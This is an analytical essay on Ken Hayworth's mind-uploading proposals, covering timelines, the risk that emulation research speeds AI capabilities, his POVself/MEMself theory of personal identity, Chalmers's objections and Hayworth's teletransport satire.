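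A commenter on the post proposed avoiding almost all of the neuroscience. Researchers would film a mouse from every angle in a laboratory full of sensors, then train a neural network to control a virtual mouse that behaves the same way. They would train a second network to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. If this worked, uploading would not require understanding how the brain works. But the virtual mouse might act like a particular mouse without sharing its memories, in which case it would not meet Hayworth's definition of an upload.

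### Keeping pace with machines

Some people want uploading because they think biological humans will be unable to keep up with AI, a reason unrelated to death. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that to match the speed and capacity of artificial systems, people will probably have to give up their biological brains in the long run. Uploading is one way to do so.

There is no good evidence that Hayworth expects people to merge with AI. In an Air & Space Magazine article about him and Koene, the journalist writes that human and machine consciousness "will merge". The quotation that follows is from Koene, who says a mind on a new substrate could process more information at a higher speed and see X-rays if its builders wanted. The procedure Hayworth describes would move one person's mind to a computer and keep it as unchanged as possible, without merging it with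 an AI.

When Hayworth gives his own reasons for mind uploading, he talks about overcoming death. In a passage on Danaylov's page for their 2013 interview, he imagines future grandchildren asking why their grandparents' generation rejected uploading "as a means of overcoming death". He also told The Chronicle Review that "the human race is on a beeline to mind uploading", which sounds like a prediction about the whole species. He then described the steps of preserving, slicing and simulating a brain, and said nothing there about competing with machines.

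Hayworth's two long podcast appearances don't provide a statement relating uploading to AI. The notes to the 2021 Brain Inspired episode list segments on brain preservation, animal models and the difference between understanding and emulating brains, but none on AI. The hosts of London Futurists introduced their 2024 conversation with him by discussing Bostrom's books on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but their summary of his own argument is about preserving brains with aldehydes and mentions his call for the cryonics community to act. Hayworth does not appear to have published anything in 2025 or 2026 about keeping pace with AI or merging with it.

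### A mid-century upload and the AI of 2026

Hayworth's earliest date for a human upload is about 2050, but AI companies are working to a much shorter timetable. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is about 22 years before Hayworth's earliest date for a human upload and about ten years before his date for a mouse upload.

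Advances in AI could help make uploading possible. AI already does much of the tracing in connectomics, and it could also help with the step that Hayworth left most open, turning a wiring diagram into a working simulation. If automated researchers can design experiments and test theories of the brain, they might do decades of neuroscience in a few years.

Schons expects AI to accelerate some parts of brain emulation enormously, but he doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process, because so much of it consists of handling tissue, which is harder to speed up. Faster tracing, for example, doesn't shorten the imaging. AI might design faster microscopes, but somebody would still have to build thousands of them and test the whole process on animals. A date well before 2050 is possible with enough help from AI, but one before 2028 isn't realistic.

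Uploads will therefore probably arrive too late to influence how people first build and control very powerful AI. This is a serious objection to using uploading as a safety strategy, which Byrnes and others have considered. It matters much less to Hayworth's plan, because preserved brains can be stored until uploading is possible. Help from AI would shorten that time, but the plan doesn't depend on it.

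A brain in cold storage still needs people or machines to maintain it until it is revived, and somebody has to want to revive it. If the arrival of powerful AI went badly enough, neither condition would hold. Hayworth's older idea of embedding brains in plastic would remove most of the maintenance, but somebody would still have to want to revive them.

### Would emulation research make AI safer?

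In 2026 the argument turned to whether emulation research might itself be dangerous. The essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a true upload could be very helpful. Such a person would have human values, could think faster and improve their own mind, and might find a way to stop dangerous AI. But its author argues that while solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be "quite bad".

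The essay calls these intermediate results partial brain emulations. They could be as small as an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. Such a simulation wouldn't be a person or have a person's values, but AI developers could still use it to make their systems more capable. One example the essay gives is Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists says it wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Schons sees the same possibility as a benefit. He describes emulations as a tool for studying nature's solutions so that people can use them elsewhere.

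When researchers lack data, they can train the missing pieces of a model until the whole model performs well, as Lappalainen's team did when they trained their fly network to detect motion. The essay's author objects that performing well is much easier than being human. A model with many trained-in pieces might behave like a person for thirty seconds, then drift away from that behavior as its unfamiliar learning rules took over. The training would make the model more capable than the raw brain data alone allowed, but also less human.

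Hayworth's shortcut for inhibitory neurons raises a similar question, since it also replaces part of the brain with something an engineer wrote. He would answer that scientists will know by then which substitutions are safe. But that answer is open to the essay's main objection, which is that if scientists know exactly which features of a brain produce intelligence and which they can leave out, AI developers will want that knowledge too.

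The author considers two ways around the problem. A single secret project could release nothing until it achieved a full upload, but the author calls this "somewhat implausible" because knowledge and staff would leak. Alternatively, researchers could copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slower changes by which it learns, so that AI developers couldn't obtain its learning methods. However, the copy couldn't form new long-term memories, and the author thinks it would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

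The case is weakest on the size of the harm. The author, who is not a neuroscientist, believes that AI research has drawn little on neuroscience so far because brain emulation has made little progress. That may be right, but companies have built very capable AI without waiting for brain research, and the faster they move, the less a partial emulation in the 2030s can add. The essay allows that an emulation project might be worth attempting if another group had already worked out the dangerous algorithms.

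It also makes a tentative exception for connectomics, Hayworth's own field, when researchers map the brain without trying to work out how it learns. Hayworth's slicing and imaging machines easily fit this exception. His memory-decoding prize is a harder case, because anyone who reads a memory from a map of synapses will probably have learned something about how the brain stores it. Byrnes is much more enthusiastic about connectomics. He points out that uploading requires a human connectome first, whether or not it also requires understanding the brain, and he thinks getting one is the slow and expensive part.

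## What future does Hayworth imagine for uploaded minds?

Hayworth imagines uploaded people leading recognizably human lives in robotic or virtual bodies that don't age. He described this future most fully in his 2010 essay, but only in a few paragraphs. Most of the essay sets out a theory of the self, because this future is worth having only if the person who wakes up in the new body is the same person who went into hospital.

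### Life after the upload

Hayworth writes that by 2110 people will commonly replace their bodies with "far superior robotic and virtual ones", and that uploading will in effect cure all aging and disease. The woman whose upload he describes goes home to friends and relatives, many of whom have also uploaded. Some evidently haven't, and he mentions no friction between the two groups. People preserved generations earlier could wake up in the same society and find their families again. One person could exist as several copies at once. Hayworth expects nobody will ask whether an upload is the same person, just as nobody asks that about someone with a transplanted heart.

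Hayworth gives none of these posthumans a larger or faster mind. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*, a journalist wrote that he hopes to be the first human to live entirely in cyberspace, but in his essay he looks forward to seeing the world of the next century "in a robotic body". The journalist also asked whether an upload would sleep, feel hunger or have emotions without hormones, and reported that such questions don't trouble him. They probably should trouble him a little, because his procedure scans only the brain and spinal cord, so engineers would have to reproduce the rest of the body's effects on moods and appetites. The essay mentions only some adjustment of the new senses.

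Hayworth (2018) ends his letter supporting aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation with the hope that patients will wake in healthy synthetic bodies. He expects the future world to be "incredibly thankful" that his generation preserved part of its history. Such gratitude would be a good reason to revive the first few hundred people, but a weaker reason to revive the millionth. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) doubts that our successors will want to bring back everyone they have records of.

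Hayworth presents this future as a choice, and told Goldstein that not everyone would want it but everyone should have the right to it. He described his own preservation as an early "retirement" to the future, with a send-off party first. His foundation has published a Brain Preservation Bill of Rights, and in a footnote he compares the struggle to legalize preservation to the struggle over abortion. Mindful's *Would You Upload Your Brain to the Cloud?* reports that he considers uploading "ethically imperative". In a draft article for Skeptic magazine, Hayworth (2015) more mildly calls it a "potentially desirable, long-term goal".

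He has also been less confident about how soon such a society might exist. The Scientific American column *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* quotes him as saying that a "future of uploaded posthumans is probably centuries away". That is much later than 2110, though a whole society of uploads could reasonably take far longer than the first upload.

### Copies, courts and ticket prices

In his 2010 essay, Hayworth doesn't discuss economic or political questions such as who would pay for the computers that uploads run on, who could switch them off, or whether two copies of one woman would share her house and vote. In his 2018 talk, he predicted that ordinary people would have to wait decades longer than the first volunteer, but he didn't discuss how that wait would affect society.

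Hayworth came closest to these subjects in a satire. *Psychological Counseling for First-time Teletransport Users* (Hayworth, 2017) expands a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit into a travel brochure from the 2150s. A booth on Earth scans a sleeping passenger for six hours while a booth on Mars builds a duplicate. A ticket costs about 30,000 Earth dollars, less than half the price of a rocket. Under a "No Duplicates Directive", only one of the two people may leave their booth, and the company kills the other.

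At first, the passenger on Earth never woke up. But in 2138 a court rules that the passenger must wake, talk to the duplicate by videophone, and then press one of two buttons to choose which of them is killed. If the passenger does nothing for 15 minutes, the duplicate on Mars dies. A second ruling, in 2144, lets a spouse wait in the destination booth and test the duplicate in person. The results include breakdowns, hostage situations and a month-long manhunt for an illegal duplicate. The brochure blames judges appointed by presidents who took money from the rocket industry.

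The story is about biological bodies and is narrated by a company that sells tickets, so it can't be taken as Hayworth's forecast or policy. But it shows that he has thought about how law and money might shape a world with copies in it. In the 2010 essay, he expected that the philosophy wouldn't seriously bother anyone. In the story, however, about 30 percent of people still refuse to teletransport decades after it became safe, because they think the person who arrives is only a copy.

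The directive solves the problem of copies' rights by leaving no copies, and the duplicate on Mars, who is awake, frightened and fully human, has no say in the decision. Chalmers imagines a gentler case, in which a man called Dave is uploaded without being destroyed. He says the digital Dave presumably has some rights, but most people would think the biological Dave keeps the friends and possessions. Hayworth's theory gives the biological Dave no special claim, so a society that accepted it would need another way to divide these between the two.

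### The point of view and the memories

In the essay, Hayworth splits the self in two. The "point of view" self, or POVself, is what someone experiences from moment to moment, roughly whatever the brain is representing right now. The "memory" self, or MEMself, is everything the person has learned: facts and personal episodes, skills and habits, and the trained circuits that let them recognize what they see. He defines both as information, so it doesn't matter which neurons carry them. A person needs both, and uploading would copy the MEMself, while running the simulation would generate a new POVself.

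He argues that only the MEMself is unique. Ken feeling happy has more in common with John feeling happy than with Ken feeling sad. If Ken and John take turns standing in the same corner of a room, they have almost the same experience. When a woman speaks Spanish, John hears words and Ken hears gibberish, but only because John is drawing on his memories. While nobody is speaking Spanish, John wouldn't notice if he had lost the language.

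Hayworth supports this with cases from neurology. A stroke in the right parietal cortex can cause hemineglect, in which patients lose awareness of the left side of their body and visual world, often without realizing it. Clive Wearing, a musician, lost his memories of past events and can't form new ones. He filled notebooks with announcements that he was alive for the first time, crossing each one out a few minutes later. Yet he seems normal when he plays the piano or makes small talk. Hayworth concludes that the POVself contains very little and can't detect the loss of memories it isn't using.

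Hayworth uses eyesight to explain why people feel otherwise. We see fine detail only in a patch about twice the width of a thumbnail at arm's length, as anyone can check by moving a playing card slowly in from the side. The whole scene seems sharp because the eyes can reach any part of it within 300 milliseconds. He adopts the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea that the brain keeps a running model of itself, and suggests that this model contains a statement that everything looks clear. It may also contain a statement that all of a person's memories are present, when they are only quick to retrieve. The feeling of "being me" would then be the same placeholder in everyone, pointing to a different store of memories in each person.

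The eyesight example is solid, and extending it to the self is a plausible guess. The neurological cases clearly show that people are bad at noticing what they have lost, which is a problem for uploading. Hayworth writes that the woman of 2110 "already knows the operation was a success" as she practises recalling her past. But by his own evidence, she could be missing a great deal and feel fine, so somebody else would have to test her.

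Wearing's case is also awkward for the idea that the MEMself is the person. If it is, much of Wearing disappeared with his memories. But if a doctor told him he would be in pain in a minute, he would have as much reason to be afraid as anyone, since a point of view seems to be enough to justify that fear.

### John and the pin

Hayworth argues against the ordinary idea of the self mainly through a story about a volunteer called John. A researcher pokes John in the arm with a large pin, then says he will do it again in ten minutes. John is anxious because he feels connected to the man who will be hurt. The researcher then plans to put John through a machine that makes a perfect copy of him, and asks which of the two Johns to poke afterwards. John, an engineer who helped build the machine, answers that it makes no difference, though he would prefer that neither be poked.

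The researcher makes the copy while John is unconscious. The two men wake, compare memories, and agree that it doesn't matter which of them is the original, so they call themselves John A and John B. The researcher then announces that he will poke John A, who is afraid. John B is visibly relieved, though he feels for John A as he would for a brother and offers to take his place. Hayworth's researcher says this proves that people are illogical about the self. Before the copying, John had no preference between the two, and now each man cares most about his own arm, although nothing important has changed.

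But John's two answers are consistent, because the copying changed his situation. Before it, he stood in the same relation to both of the men who would wake up, so he had no reason to favor either. Afterwards there are two people, and the man who gets poked will be a continuation of John A. He will remember sitting in John A's chair and hearing the threat, and John B won't. The two Johns are in symmetrical positions, but John A is still related differently to his own future than to John B's.

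Hayworth used a similar example against Michael Hendricks, the worm researcher, who had objected that an upload would be a new person whose experience you couldn't share. Hayworth replied that nobody expects one laptop to read another's memory just because the two hold the same files. He then asked Hendricks to imagine that he wakes up in one of two identical rooms, with an exact copy of himself in the other, and that someone blows up one of the rooms at random. Hayworth said it can't matter to a materialist whether the original or the copy dies.

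Hendricks agreed that neither man would be more real than the other, but said each would still rather not be the one blown up. An evolved instinct for self-preservation is enough to explain that preference, he said, without any magic. The example is a good argument against the view that the original has something special that the copy lacks. But it doesn't show that the man in the exploding room loses nothing, which is what someone considering a destructive upload wants to know.

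### What evolution explains

Hayworth and Hendricks agree that the instinct comes from evolution. Hayworth argues that throughout human evolution people had one body to protect and no copies, so natural selection gave them a powerful concern for that body's future. He says that treating the resulting intuition as proof that uploading fails is like concluding that the sun goes round the earth because it looks that way.

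This is a good reply to someone whose only argument is the intuition. If people would feel this way whether or not uploading preserved them, the feeling isn't evidence either way. But an intuition can have an evolutionary origin and still be right. In the teletransport story, Hayworth's narrator compares the passengers' fear to the fear of heights, which airlines avoid triggering by giving their planes opaque floors. The fear of heights is accurate, because falling does kill people. Passengers can ignore it because the plane holds them up, and engineers can demonstrate that. Hayworth needs an equally independent reason to think that a person survives as a copy, and he relies on the claim that the MEMself is the true self.

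The brochure's argument from amnesia is better. After receiving drugs before surgery, patients can be awake and talking for up to an hour that they will never remember. Nobody thinks the patient has died. A passenger who spends an hour in the booth on Earth and is then killed leaves behind someone on Mars with the same gap in memory. Anyone who thinks the passenger dies but the patient doesn't has to explain the difference. The obvious answer is that the patient's brain survives. Hayworth would say that this shouldn't matter, and neither side can resolve this disagreement. The brochure also concedes that a gap of months or years would be concerning, so the argument covers only copies that have had little time to diverge from the original.

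Hayworth admits in the essay that each person has to decide what to count as their true self, because science "gives us only facts not value judgments". This is in tension with his title, "Killed by Bad Philosophy", since someone who weighed the same facts and turned down uploading would die because of a preference, not a philosophical mistake.

### A philosopher's doubts

Chalmers is a useful opponent because he accepts much of Hayworth's case. He thinks a good enough simulation of a brain would probably be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain piece by piece with equivalent circuits, and finds it hard to believe that the person's consciousness would fade or vanish while they kept behaving normally and noticed nothing.

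But Chalmers argues that being conscious in the same way doesn't make two beings the same person. If he had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, and someone killed Chalmers but spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, and the twin's survival would be at best some consolation. He applies the same reasoning to uploading. If technicians scan Dave harmlessly and start a digital copy, most people would say that the biological man is Dave and the copy isn't. Destroying the biological man doesn't obviously turn the copy into Dave, so a destructive upload, the kind Hayworth proposes, may kill Dave.

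Chalmers thinks Parfit offers the best reply. When one person splits into two, neither is strictly identical to the original, but the original may survive in both, and survival is what matters. This is close to Hayworth's position. When asked when copies become separate individuals, Hayworth says there is "no real answer", because it depends on how someone weighs memories against the point of view.

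Chalmers and Hayworth disagree about gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing one percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to name a month in which Dave dies, and if he survives that, he may well survive a faster version, or even an instant one. Chalmers leans toward optimism about destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo it, and he is confident that the gradual method is the safest. Hayworth dismisses demands for gradual replacement as a product of confusion. The argument is unsettled, so Chalmers's caution seems more reasonable for anyone who has the choice. A patient dying today doesn't have it, and a copy that may or may not be them could still be better than nothing.

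Philosophers are divided as well. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 percent leaned toward thinking a person survives teletransportation and 31 percent toward thinking the person dies. Of those who thought psychological continuity makes someone the same person, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who thought biology does.

*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises a different problem, which applies to Hayworth although the excerpted argument is about transhumanists in general.

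To think uploading is possible, transhumanists have to see a person as just a pattern of psychological or physical features. But the paper, following Parfit, holds that personal survival matters only if identity is more than that pattern. Hayworth would probably reply that he cares about the pattern anyway. He writes that he feels as protective of his future uploaded self as of his future physical self.

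### "They really are you"

Hayworth argues that someone who identifies with their memories can regard uploading as a cure for death, while someone who identifies with the POVself has to accept that its core, the bare fact of having a point of view, is the same in everyone. On the second view, personal death means little, and we should treat our neighbors as ourselves "because they really are you". He notes the resemblance to Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy which holds that each self is identical to all others. Hayworth himself accepts both views and thinks how to balance them is a matter of personal preference. Holding both lets him value each person as unique and still feel a strong bond with all of humanity. It also gives him what he considers a scientific basis for morality, in which hurting someone else is wrong for the same reason that hurting him is.

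The theory is not enough to support this conclusion, though it is attractive. Two people can have very similar experiences and still be two people, and one can be in agony while the other feels nothing. Most of us also don't need to believe that a stranger is us to think that hurting them is wrong.

The theory has a harsher implication for a society with copies, which Hayworth doesn't draw. If memories make a person irreplaceable, then painlessly killing a copy made an hour ago destroys only an hour of unique memories. The teletransport company reasons this way. The shared point of view gives Hayworth grounds to object to a copy's pain or terror, but less clearly to a death that involves neither.

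Hayworth returned to these themes in a three-part film for the Galactic Public Archives. Its director, Boston (2014), in *Dr. Ken Hayworth*, calls him a "self-described transhumanist" and says he gives an emphatic yes when asked whether he would preserve his brain. The other two parts are about whether viewers would upload their minds and what would become of the "I" if people could build a brain. The Lifeboat Foundation's *If we can build a brain, what is the future of “I”?* includes the film-makers' synopsis of the last part, which describes consciousness as the product of a self-model and adds that this doesn't necessarily explain the role of morals. The self-model is the one in Hayworth's essay, where he had already offered an answer about morals.

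### Experimental philosophy

In his 2018 talk to the Carboncopies Foundation, Hayworth asked what good a project costing tens of billions of dollars would do for humanity. He answered that the first successful upload would begin an era of "experimental philosophy", a revolution in understanding what consciousness and the self are and what states of mind are possible. He didn't mention curing death. The first volunteer would be the Neil Armstrong of uploading. With complete access to the volunteer's simulated brain, people could explore consciousness in ways nobody can yet imagine, and learn something about "the next stage of human evolution". He said this is what really excites him about uploading.

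He didn't say what that next stage might be or what protection the volunteer would have. Protection matters a good deal because researchers could pause, copy or alter the volunteer, who, unlike Armstrong, couldn't come home.

Such experiments might answer some of the questions in the essay. Researchers could switch off particular memories and see what the volunteer noticed, which would be a far cleaner test than a stroke. They would find it harder to test whether a person survives uploading, because an upload with all of Dave's memories would say it was Dave whether or not Dave had died on the operating table.

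Six years earlier, the same prospect had worried him. Goldstein asked whether immortality might bring problems nobody could foresee. Hayworth answered that people would come to understand the brain as well as they now understand a computer, and might find that their ideas about the self, mortality and the meaning of existence were "fundamentally wrong". He had already argued in 2010 that the ordinary idea of the self was wrong, and had seen this as a reason for kindness. This time he lowered his voice and said that we might "lose part of our humanity because we know too much". He said he tried not to pursue the thought too far "because I feel that I would go mad".
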